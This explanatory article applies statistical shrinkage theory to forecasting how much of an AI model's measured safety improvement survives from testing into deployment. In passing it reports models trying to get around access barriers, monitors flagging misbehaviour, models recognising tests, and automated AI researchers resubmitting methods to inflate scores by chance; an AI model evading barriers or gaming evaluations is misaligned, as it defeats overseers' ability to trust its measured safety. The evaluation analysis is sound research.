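# Using statistical shrinkage to forecast how far AI safety gains fall between testing and deployment

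## What is measured before release and what is measured in use

In statistics, shrinkage is how much weaker a fitted relationship looks on new data than on the data used to fit it. For example, a formula that predicts exam results from study habits will usually predict less well for next year's students than for the students whose records were used to create it. Statisticians have studied this weakening for decades and can often estimate its size in advance.

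Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face what looks like a similar drop. They test each new model for unwanted behaviour before release, and often find that it shows less of it than the last one. Once people start using the model, the improvement may turn out smaller than it was in the tests, or occasionally larger. It is an open question whether statistical shrinkage can forecast how much of the improvement will remain in use.

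### How a safety evaluation works

To run a safety evaluation, a developer collects prompts, which may be single questions or long conversations that stop just before the model's turn. The model answers each one, and a grader, usually another language model with written instructions, marks each answer as acceptable or not. The failure rate is the share of unacceptable answers. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) defines the evaluation as an estimate of how often a model produces harm on prompts drawn from a fixed distribution. That distribution, called the evaluation distribution, is the population of prompts and settings from which the test's items come.

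OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's chat models, contains a typical set of results. Its metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses in which the grader found no breach of OpenAI's policies. The model scored 0.957 on requests for help with non-violent crime and 0.703 on gore, so it failed on about 4% of the first set and 30% of the second. In OpenAI's standard tests, the grader judges only the final response of a conversation, while in its simulated mental-health conversations, a breach in any response counts. Switching from one rule to the other would change the failure rate even if the model stayed the same.

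*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because chance partly determined which questions were in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

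### Training, tuning, held-out and deployment data

Developers use examples called training data to adjust the model, and a second batch, the tuning data, to choose among versions, settings and instructions. The model does not learn directly from the tuning data, but the developers' choices depend on it, so a good score on it is partly a result of those choices. A held-out set is test data used in neither step. Some evaluators take extra measures to guarantee this separation. For example, NIST (2026) has started AITE, a programme that tests volunteered models on blind data in a sequestered environment.

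"Held-out" test prompts vary in how separate they are from the training data. The least separate are new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two stronger kinds of separation. Half of the prompts in its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. After it had finished training Astra, OpenAI also built some of its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, so the prompts in those tests could not have influenced the model.

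Deployment data are the conversations and tasks that a released model handles, and the population they come from is the deployment distribution. A developer can sample these conversations, run the same kind of grader over them and count failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did so at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They reported failures per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one response by the model. Their sample covers only part of real use, because it leaves out business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with file attachments and users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

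### Why the raw levels cannot be compared

A 10% failure rate on a test almost never means that a model fails 10% of the time in ordinary use. OpenAI's regular test set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts chosen because they had previously led its models to misbehave, and in the Astra card OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that developers want evaluations both to stress a model in rare situations and to show how often it will misbehave once released. Hard prompts serve the first purpose. They also keep the test useful as models improve, since a test on which every model scores 99% cannot distinguish between them.

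Live traffic consists mostly of requests for recipes, code and help with emails, and failures number in the tens per 100,000 turns. No fixed factor converts the failure rate in testing to the rate in use. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 failed on 9.1% of the hard prompts about violence and 3.9% of those about sexual content. In use, the order reversed, with 11.4 failures per 100,000 turns for violence and 88.7 for sexual content. The test rate was therefore about 800 times the live rate for violence and about 44 times for sexual content.

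The system tested before release may also differ from the one people use. OpenAI runs its hard-prompt tests on the bare model, without the filters and other safeguards used in the product. Other evaluators sometimes test the whole system, intentionally or not. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores on the safety benchmark *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), but only because their providers' moderation software blocked the prompts before they reached the models.

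The instructions given to a model can also change the size of an improvement. OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated office tasks that offered many chances to do harm, such as making unauthorized purchases. Without any special instructions, harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% of runs for Sol to 3.4% for Astra, a more than fivefold improvement. With the policy that users get by default, which tells the model when to stop and ask for approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. This improvement was less than threefold because the policy had already prevented many of the harmful outcomes that switching to Astra would have prevented.

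### Measuring a safety gain

Because the levels are not comparable, it is more useful to compare changes. A safety gain is the fall in a measured rate of unwanted behaviour from one model or method to the next. Suppose the failure rate falls from 8% to 2% on a test, and from 40 to 20 per 100,000 turns in use. The share of the gain that carried over depends on the scale used to measure the two falls.

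| Scale | Gain on the test | Gain in use | Gain in use ÷ gain on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 6 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points | 0.003 |
| Percentage fall | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Logarithm of the ratio (old rate ÷ new rate) | ln 4 = 1.39 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.5 |

The difference is the right scale for counting harm. Over a billion turns, a fall of 20 per 100,000 means 200,000 fewer failures. But it is useless for judging how much of the gain carried over, because nearly all of the gap between 6 points and 0.02 points comes from the difficulty of the test prompts. The percentage fall removes that problem and is easy to read, but it does not add up across releases, since two successive falls of 50% make a fall of 75%. Changes in the logarithm do add up, and a halving and a doubling have the same size with opposite signs.

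The last row of the table gives the retained share, which is the logarithm of the change in the failure rate in deployment, divided by the logarithm of its change on the evaluation:

retained share = ln(old rate in use ÷ new rate in use) ÷ ln(old test rate ÷ new test rate)

In the example, this is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. A value of 1 means the rate fell by the same factor in both places, and 0 means the rate did not change in use. Values can exceed 1, and a negative value means that a model that improved on the test got worse in use, or the reverse.

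If a test exaggerates every model's failure rate by the same factor, that factor cancels and the retained share is exactly 1, however hard the prompts are. In the example, the factor fell from 200 for the old model to 100 for the new one. The retained share can also be used as an exponent. If it stays at 0.5 from one release to the next, the failure rate in use is proportional to the square root of the test rate, so it halves each time the test rate falls to a quarter. Williams and colleagues fitted an equation of this form, with a separate exponent for each kind of misbehaviour.

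Developers often report the rate of safe responses instead of the rate of failures, which can make a large reduction in failures look small. On one of OpenAI's tests of hidden malicious instructions, Astra's success rate was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. This gain of under four percentage points cut the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

The retained share can't be calculated directly when the test rate falls to zero, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Williams and colleagues avoid this with a standard correction, Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a failure to the count and one trial to the total. However, the correction makes the retained share depend on the size of the test. If failures fall from 10 in 200 to none while the rate in use halves, the smoothed test rate falls by a factor of 21 and the retained share is 0.23. If failures fall from 100 in 2,000 to none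 and the rate in use again halves, the factor is 201 and the retained share is 0.13, even though the unsmoothed test rate falls from 5% to zero in both cases.

Small changes on the test also cause problems, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero that may be mostly noise. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about emotional dependence on the chatbot, 3.7% of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses broke the company's policies, up from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant, but the increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI saw no rise in such responses in trials with live users. A real deterioration on the test may not have carried over to live use, or the increase on the test may have been noise.

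Real figures for one pair of models show how rough an estimate can be. One of the tests that OpenAI built after training Astra starts each run just after the model has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with both models, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. The log gain in the replays is about 0.63 times the log gain on the test. This ratio is at best a rough stand-in for the retained share, because the flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides evading barriers and the replays only simulate use. The counts of 73 and 34 are also small. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.3 to nearly 1, before allowing for any error in the test itself.

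### Two gaps

Two different drops in performance are easy to confuse. The first is between training data and held-out data. A model may do better on the examples it was trained on than on fresh examples of the same kind, because it has partly learned quirks of that particular sample. The second drop, between held-out data and deployment, occurs because the two sets come from different populations, even though the model has seen neither.

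A developer can close the first gap completely without narrowing the second. Astra's training could not have included the test with the barriers, so memorized items did not contribute to its 19%. But every run in that test begins at a barrier, which is not how most working days begin. Adding more questions of the same sort would not narrow the second gap either. It would bring the developer closer to what NIST calls generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on questions similar to the test's, and those may be nothing like the questions users ask.

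Shrinkage theory was developed for the first gap, and in its basic form it assumes that the new data come from the same population as the old. The second gap is the one that matters to a developer about to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evaluation gap". In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, it warns that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly finds that safety metrics can improve while the properties they represent remain uncertain.

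Neither of those judgements rules out a forecast. A drop can be large and still be predictable, if it is about the same size each time or if its size depends on things a developer can measure before release. So can the first gap, or the theory that explains it, forecast the second? The answer may differ from one cause to another, and several could be at work at once:

- selection, when developers pick a model or a set of prompts because of an extreme result;
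- training on material close to the test;
- a different mix of inputs in use;
- different behaviour on the same recorded input, for instance because the tools or instructions around the model have changed;
- recognition by the model that it is being tested;
- attackers who adapt to the released model.

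## Why a fitted relationship looks weaker on new data

The theory of the first gap, between the data used for fitting and fresh data of the same kind, began in educational research. In 1931 Larson split a sample at random, used one part to fit an equation that predicted one quantity from several others, and tested the equation on the other part to see how far the correlation fell. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, writes that Larson drew "statistically reckless inferences" from the size of the drop, and that these led Wherry to publish a formula for it, also in 1931. Wherry's formula estimates the drop from a single sample.

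Half a century later, Copas (1983), in *Regression, Prediction and Shrinkage*, proposed correcting for the drop in advance by scaling down a fitted equation's predictions, since such an equation nearly always does worse on new data. Under certain assumptions, this gives a lower average error than leaving the predictions alone, whatever the true relationship is.

### The derivation

The effect appears even when the fitted equation is just an average. Suppose someone measures 100 people and uses their average height to predict the height of anyone else. No other single number, not even the population's true average, gives a smaller total squared error for those 100 people, so the error on the sample looks too small. The sample average also differs slightly from the true average, which makes the error on new people slightly larger than it would be if the true average were used.

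An equation with several coefficients works the same way. Least squares, the standard method of fitting, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Suppose there are n observations and p coefficients, and that each outcome is the true value of the equation plus independent noise with variance σ². The n noise values can be treated as an arrow in n-dimensional space, with an expected squared length of σ² for each dimension. By adjusting its p coefficients, the fitted equation can match any pattern in p of those dimensions, so it absorbs the noise there and leaves only the noise in the other n − p. The leftover squared error is (n − p)σ² in total, or, per observation:

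expected squared error on the fitting data = σ²(1 − p/n)

Now suppose new outcomes arrive for the same inputs. Their own noise contributes σ² per observation. The noise that the equation absorbed earlier is still in its predictions, where it is now simply a mistake of pσ² in total. The old and new noise are independent, so the two errors add:

expected squared error on new outcomes = σ²(1 + p/n)

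With n = 100 and p = 10, the error is 0.90σ² on the fitting data and 1.10σ² on the new outcomes, which is 22% higher. If p equaled n, the error would be zero on the fitting data and 2σ² on the new outcomes.

Statisticians call the difference between the two errors, 2σ²p/n, the optimism of the fit. Bradley Efron's formula for optimism replaces p with a more general quantity called the degrees of freedom, which equals the number of coefficients for least squares. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) starts from Efron's formula.

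New cases usually bring new inputs as well as new outcomes, which adds to the error. Rosset (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, proved that for least squares, new inputs increase both the error from fitting the wrong shape of equation and the error from noisy coefficients. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the equation has the right shape and no intercept, the expected error is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)). With n = 100 observations and p = 10 coefficients, this is 1.11σ², compared with 1.10σ² at the old inputs. With 50 coefficients, it is 2.02σ², compared with 1.50σ² at the old inputs.

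Simulations show the same pattern. Mielke, Berry and colleagues (1997), in *A Single-Sample Estimate of Shrinkage in Meteorological Forecasting*, drew 10,000 samples of 100 cases from a population of 3,958 and fitted a least-squares equation with 10 predictors to each. An index of agreement between forecast and outcome averaged 0.538 on the samples used for fitting and 0.482 on new ones. An equation fitted to the whole population scored 0.512, about midway between the two. With samples of only 15 cases, the average fell from 0.766 on the samples used for fitting to 0.247 on new ones.

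### Adjusted R²

Researchers usually report the strength of a fitted relationship as R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the equation accounts for. R² is too high for the reason just derived. Ten columns of random numbers, fitted to 100 outcomes that have nothing to do with them, give an R² of about 0.10 on average. The usual correction is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

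where p now counts the predictors and leaves out the intercept. For an R² of 0.30 with 100 observations and 10 predictors, this is 1 − 0.70 × 99/89, or about 0.22. Many people call this Wherry's formula, but Walker (2007), in *A Comparison of Eight Shrinkage Formulas under Extreme Conditions*, attributes it to Ezekiel (1930). Wherry's own version divides by n − p and gives 0.23. According to Karch (2020), in *Improving on Adjusted R-Squared*, the usual version comes out slightly too low in very small samples, by up to 0.05 with ten observations, but with 150 it is almost exactly right on average.

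Adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation the best possible equation with those predictors would account for. It doesn't forecast how the fitted equation will do on new cases, because the fitted coefficients are slightly wrong. Kennedy, in *Estimation of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, warns that researchers commonly use Wherry's formula to make that forecast, which is not its purpose.

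Other formulas are meant for that. Walker (2007), in *Estimation Methods for Cross-Validation Prediction Accuracy*, lists several, of which Rozeboom's (1978) is the simplest:

expected R² on new cases = 1 − (1 − R²)(n + p)/(n − p)

The fraction is the ratio of the two errors derived above, (1 + p/n) to (1 − p/n). In the example it is 110/90, so the unexplained share rises from 0.70 to 0.86 and R² falls to 0.14, less than half of the original 0.30. The Nicholson–Lord and Stein–Darlington formulas, also on Walker's list, give 0.14 and 0.12. The first part of the drop, from 0.30 to 0.22, removes apparent fit that was never real. The rest comes from using estimated coefficients in place of the true ones.

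The loss depends heavily on the amount of data. The table shows what happens to an R² of 0.30 with 10 predictors as the number of observations grows.

| Observations | R² on the fitting data | Adjusted R² | Expected R² on new cases (Rozeboom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The negative value in the first row means the equation would predict new cases less accurately than using the average outcome as the prediction every time.

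### The calibration slope and the shrinkage factor

R² measures how close the predictions are to the actual outcomes, while Copas's measure, the calibration slope, shows what is wrong with them. It is the slope of the best straight line through a plot of actual outcomes against the fitted equation's predictions for new cases. If the slope is 1, a case predicted to be 10 points above average is expected to be 10 points above average. If it is 0.7, the case is expected to be only 7 points above.

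Overfitting pushes the slope below 1 because noise in the coefficients spreads the predictions out. Some cases get a high prediction because they are likely to have a high outcome, and others because errors in the coefficients raise their predictions. The outcomes in the second group are not high, so the predictions as a whole are too extreme.

A forecaster can estimate the slope without new data. The shrinkage factor proposed by van Houwelingen and le Cessie, which Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, tested in simulations, is

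shrinkage factor = (model χ² − p) / model χ²

Model χ² is twice the log-likelihood gained by adding the predictors to the equation, so it measures how much they improve the fit. A useless predictor raises it by about 1 on average, so chance would account for roughly p of the total, and the factor is the remaining share. In the running example, χ² is −100 × ln(0.70), or about 35.7, and the factor is 25.7/35.7 = 0.72. The forecaster multiplies every coefficient by 0.72 and then resets the intercept so that the average prediction is still correct. Bilger and Manning (2011), in *Measuring overfitting and mispecification in nonlinear models*, derived an approximation of the same form for a broad family of equations, including those for yes-or-no outcomes and counts.

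The p in the factor has to count every predictor the researcher considered, even those later dropped, because selecting predictors is a form of fitting.

The factor is right on average, but it can be badly wrong for a single dataset. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 60 scenarios 1,000 times each. Shrinking the coefficients improved the average calibration slope, but it often made the slopes vary more from sample to sample. For most methods, the correlation between the amount of shrinkage applied and the amount needed was negative. This makes sense for the χ² factor, because when chance exaggerates a relationship, χ² is high and the formula applies little shrinkage, even though the predictions need the most then.

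One example from medicine is a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer, built using data from 754 patients and 52 candidate parameters. The formula gave a shrinkage factor of 0.89, which predicted that the risk estimates would be too extreme for new patients. On 312 other patients, the calibration slope was 1.09, so the estimates were slightly too cautious, and shrinking them would have moved the slope to 1.22. Chance could explain much of this because the second group was small. A developer forecasting the effect of one release also has a single case and no average to rely on.

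### When new cases come from a different population

All of these formulas assume that the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Bilger and Manning say explicitly that the data's probability distribution must not change from one sample to the next. Larson's random division guaranteed this, but other checks on new data do not. Stone mentions studies of crime in which several years might separate the sample used to build a predictor from the one used to test it, and the population could have changed in that time.

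In 1986, Jones and Copas studied how robust shrinkage predictors are to differences between past and future data. To see why such differences matter, suppose there are 100 observations and ten uncorrelated predictors, and that the noise and each predictor have variance 1. Only the first predictor affects the outcome, and it contributes 0.3 to the outcome's variance. Each estimated coefficient has an error variance of about 1/100, so the ten together add about 0.1 to the variance of the predictions. The calibration slope for new cases from the same population is then about 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

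If future cases differ from one another only in the first predictor, just one coefficient's error matters, and the slope is 0.3/0.31, or 0.97. If they differ only in the other nine, the predictions vary but the expected outcome does not, and the slope is zero. Both are examples of covariate shift, since the relationship between inputs and outcome is unchanged. The factor of 0.75 is wrong in both cases. Multiplying the coefficients by 0.75 reduces the avoidable part of the squared error from 0.100 to 0.075 for cases from the original population, but increases it from 0.010 to 0.024 for cases that vary only in the first predictor. Copas's guarantee that shrinking beats least squares therefore may not hold once the mix of inputs changes.

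A change in the relationship itself, or conditional shift, can change the slope more. If the first predictor has half its former effect in the new population, the slope falls from 0.75 to 0.375. If the effect doubles, the slope rises to 1.5, and the predictions are not extreme enough. The original 100 observations are the same in both cases, so no formula based on them alone could distinguish the two. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) gives an exact expression for the prediction error of ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, when the relationship changes at test time. To calculate the error from this expression, a forecaster has to know how the relationship changed. The random shift model avoids this requirement by treating the change as many small perturbations with no common direction,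 which is itself a strong assumption.

A slope below 1 can come from an equation of the wrong shape rather than from overfitting, even when the population stays the same. Bilger and Manning show that the slope on new data is the product of two factors, one for each cause. The wrong-shape factor can be greater than 1 and hide overfitting. If it is 1.25 and the overfitting factor is 0.8, the slope is exactly 1.

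When medical statisticians apply a model to a new group of patients, they can collect some outcomes there and adjust the model to them. In *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004) compared ways of doing this and found simple adjustments preferable to extensive revisions. They recommend extensive revisions only when the sample from the new setting is relatively large. Shrinkage was also useful for pulling the revised coefficients towards simply recalibrated ones, but both sets of coefficients relied on outcomes from the new patients.

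### Why counting parameters fails for large neural networks

These formulas don't work with a language model's parameter count, even when the population stays the same. With 100 observations and 1,000 parameters, σ²(1 − p/n) gives an impossible squared error of −9σ². The derivation assumes that each coefficient absorbs a separate dimension of noise, but 100 observations have only 100 dimensions.

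Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, point out that neural networks often have many more parameters than data points and still generalize well. As a network gains parameters, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. The paper explains much of this behavior with "effective dimensionality", which counts only the directions in parameter space that the data determine.

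In ridge regression, a coefficient can count as less than one parameter because a penalty shrinks it toward zero. The shrinkage is stronger where the data contain less information about the coefficient. If the inputs are uncorrelated, each coefficient counts as d/(d + λ) of a parameter, where d is the sum of squares of its input and λ is the strength of the penalty. This fraction is 0.9 when d is nine times λ, and 0.1 when λ is nine times d. The effective number of parameters is the sum of these fractions, so a model with a thousand coefficients can have as few as twenty effective parameters.

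*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) applied a measure of this kind to decision trees, boosting (which adds up many small models) and linear regression on random features. The error no longer showed a double descent when plotted against the effective number of parameters used on unseen inputs. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* defines the degrees of freedom of any method as the number of predictors that would give least squares the same optimism, and extends the definition to new inputs. So the theory still applies to large models, but a developer can no longer work out the effective number of parameters from the model's size alone.

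The old formulas still apply to small equations that developers fit themselves, such as the one Williams and colleagues used to link failure rates on tests to failure rates in use. These equations have few coefficients, but developers also have few past releases to fit them to. With two coefficients and six releases, for example, the expected squared error on new outcomes would be (1 + 2/6)/(1 − 2/6) = 2 times the squared error on the six releases used to fit the equation.

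### What a held-out score already includes

A developer doesn't need a formula for the language model itself, because they can measure the result directly. Stone describes a cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the data without looking at it, fits whatever equations he likes to the rest, and then relies on the unseen part for an "unbiased judgment". When data are scarce, he can instead leave out one case at a time, refit the equation to the others and predict the missing case. In the simulation by Mielke and colleagues with 100 cases and 10 predictors, leaving out one case at a time gave an average score of 0.478, close to the 0.482 that the equations achieved on new samples. Refitting a large language model thousands of times would be too expensive, so developers keep a single held-out set.

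An untouched held-out set is new data to the model, so a score on it already includes the loss from fitting. If a model fails on 2% of held-out prompts, the best forecast for another batch from the same source is also 2%. Applying a shrinkage factor to that result would correct for the same loss twice, like lowering the R² of 0.14 that an equation achieved on new cases. The same is true of a safety gain if neither of the two models being compared was trained or chosen using the test.

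The held-out score does not account for any difference between the source of the prompts and real use. Mielke and colleagues cite an objection by Maltz (1994) that a successful check on held-out data may show only that the split produced two similar groups. Random splitting is meant to produce similar groups so that the check can estimate overfitting, but this also means the check cannot help a forecaster detect how deployment differs from testing.

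A larger test reduces only the sampling error. In the earlier example, the failure rate on the test fell fourfold, from 8% to 2%. With 1,000 independent prompts for each model, the 95% interval for that improvement is about 2.5 to 6.5 times. With 100,000 prompts, it narrows to 3.8 to 4.2 times, but the failure rate in use has still only halved.

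## How selection inflates a measured safety gain

A held-out score needs no correction for fitting if nobody used the test to choose between models. But developers often train several versions of a model, test them all and release the one with the fewest failures. Which version that is depends partly on luck, so its score usually overstates how safe it is.

### The best of many noisy results

Suppose a developer tries 100 equally good methods for making a model safer and measures the improvement from each with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the method with the highest measured improvement appears about 7.5 points better than it is. With ten methods the excess is 4.6 points, and with 1,000 it is 9.7.

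Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value. If three options are equally good, the estimate for the chosen one is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. The excess is smaller when the options differ, because luck then has less influence on the choice. It is 0.54 standard errors when the true values are one standard error apart and 0.07 when they are three apart, according to the paper's 2007 correction.

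*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the mistake is in the forecast of how well the chosen option will do. The choice itself may still be sound, because the option with the highest estimate is the best bet if all the estimates are equally precise.

Selection can greatly inflate a measured safety gain when failures are rare. Suppose an old model fails on 8% of prompts, and a developer trains ten new versions that all have a true failure rate of 3%. On a test of 500 prompts, if the versions' errors are independent, the luckiest version will fail on about 1.9%. The failure rate then seems to have fallen by a factor of more than 4, when it has really fallen by a factor of 2.7. If the rate in use also falls by a factor of 2.7, the retained share is 0.68, and selection alone explains why the share is below 1.

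### Estimating the true lead

When the methods do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. The standard way to estimate that part is to assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and that each measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Then

expected true lead = B × observed lead, where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Both leads are measured from the average of all the methods. The observed results have a variance of τ² + σ², and B is the share of it that comes from real differences, τ². B is a shrinkage factor, like the one for regression coefficients. If τ is 4 points and σ is 3, B is 16/25 = 0.64, and a method with an observed lead of 10 points has an expected true lead of 6.4. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 11.1. If the methods are all equally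 good, τ and B are zero and none of the lead is real.

The size of the lead to expect depends on the number of methods, even though that number does not appear in the formula. With 100 methods and the same τ and σ, the observed results have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best one will lead by about 12.5 points on average, of which 8 are real.

Only the best method's lead over the average method should shrink, not its whole improvement over the old model. If the average method improves on the old model by 20 points and the best by 30, the forecast for the best is 20 + 0.64 × 10 = 26.4 points. Multiplying the full 30 by 0.64 would give 19.2, less than the average method's improvement.

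A developer usually knows σ from the size of the test but has to estimate τ. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, reviews methods for doing this, which grew out of work by Charles Stein and later by Bradley Efron and Morris. The basic method estimates τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed results. (Morris uses B for the weight on the group average, so his B is 1 minus the B used here.) Stein proved that with at least four equally precise results, shrinking them towards their average in this way gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true effects are. Morris points out that this guarantee applies to the group, not to each result individually. A forecast for the winner alone therefore depends more heavily on the assumption that the true effects follow a normal distribution.

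Shrinkage can also change which method looks best. Suppose a second method has an observed lead of 9 points, but a larger test has reduced its standard error to 1 point. Its B is 16/17, so its expected true lead is 8.5 points, compared with 6.4 for the method with an observed lead of 10.

### Prompts chosen because an older model failed

Developers also select prompts. To build a hard test, they may run a model on a large set of prompts and keep those it failed. Suppose the model fails 5% of the time on each of 900 prompts and half the time on each of another 100. One run produces about 95 failures, 45 from the first group and 50 from the second. If the developer runs the same model again on those 95 prompts, it will fail about 2 of the 45 and 25 of the 50, or 29% of the set. The measured failure rate drops from 100% to 29% even though the model hasn't changed.

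This is an example of regression to the mean, in which items selected for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when measured again. Many of the 95 prompts were in the set only because the model happened to fail on them once.

A developer can correct for this by rerunning the old model on the selected prompts and using its new failure rate as the baseline. Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one on every prompt. On the selected set, the new model will fail about 14% of the time and the rerun old model about 28%, which gives the correct twofold improvement. Using the old model's original 100% failure rate as the baseline would make the improvement look sevenfold.

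Rerunning the old model does not help when the two models have different weaknesses. Suppose the new model is as unsafe overall as the old one, but the 100 prompts on which it fails half the time are all among the 900 on which the old model rarely failed. About five of the 95 selected prompts will be hard for the new model, so it will fail on about 7% of the set. The old model failed on 29% in the rerun, so the new model appears about four times as safe even though it is no safer overall.

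Selecting the prompts with a third model would remove this bias if that model shares no more weaknesses with one of the compared models than with the other. An earlier model from the same developer may not qualify, because its immediate successor may share more of its weaknesses than later models do. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts come from earlier models' failures, so they could be biased in this way.

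### Using one test set many times

A developer who tests a model, changes it in response to the score and then tests it again is adapting the model to that set of questions. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalized this problem, known as adaptive data analysis. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack that exploits it that same year.

A simple version of the attack uses a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 400 sets of random answers and learns only the overall score of each. The best set will score about 55%, which is the ordinary winner's curse. But the attacker can reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and take the majority answer to each question across all 400 sets. These combined answers will score about 69% on the test, but the same procedure would get only 50% on new questions.

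*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) summarizes the theory on how many questions a test needs to give accurate scores. If developers choose their submissions without looking at earlier scores, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If they adapt to the scores, it can grow with the square root. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

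In practice, reusing tests has done much less damage than this worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle divides each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and their scores on the other part determine the final ranking. The two scores were close in most contests, even though some received tens of thousands of submissions. Among the top submissions, any overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. The clear exceptions had very small test sets or had not divided the data at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, far more than many language-model tests contain.

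Even deliberately tuning on the test set may inflate scores only slightly. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 small models and compared using separate validation data with using the test set itself to choose among 30 training configurations. Choosing on the test set raised test scores, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the two image tasks, both methods picked the same configuration in more than 40% of runs.

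Blum and Hardt suggested that this resilience arises because researchers mostly respond to clear improvements on the best score so far, and so learn little about the test from most submissions. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because a submission can then be the best in many ways. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions, each of which assigned prompts at random to one of two models, and then combined the submissions by majority vote, much as in the example above. When the attacker learned only about new records in the overall score, the combined system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This happened in 95% of trials when the attacker saw task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

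Safety evaluations usually score several criteria separately, such as violence, self-harm and jailbreaks. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Automated development may come closer to an attack, since some of Anthropic's automated AI researchers resubmitted methods to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Evidence from language-model leaderboards

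Recent studies have measured the winner's curse on tests of ability, where many developers compete for the top score. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated it for 14 benchmarks. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, had results for 173 systems on 500 programming tasks. The two joint leaders scored 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a test with only 50 tasks.

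An excess of 0.9 points is much less than we would expect if all 173 systems were equally good and had independent errors. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so under those assumptions the top scorer would look about 4.9 points better than it is. But most of the systems are too far behind to win by luck. Systems also tend to fail on the same difficult tasks, so an easy selection of tasks raises all their scores together and has less effect on which one wins.

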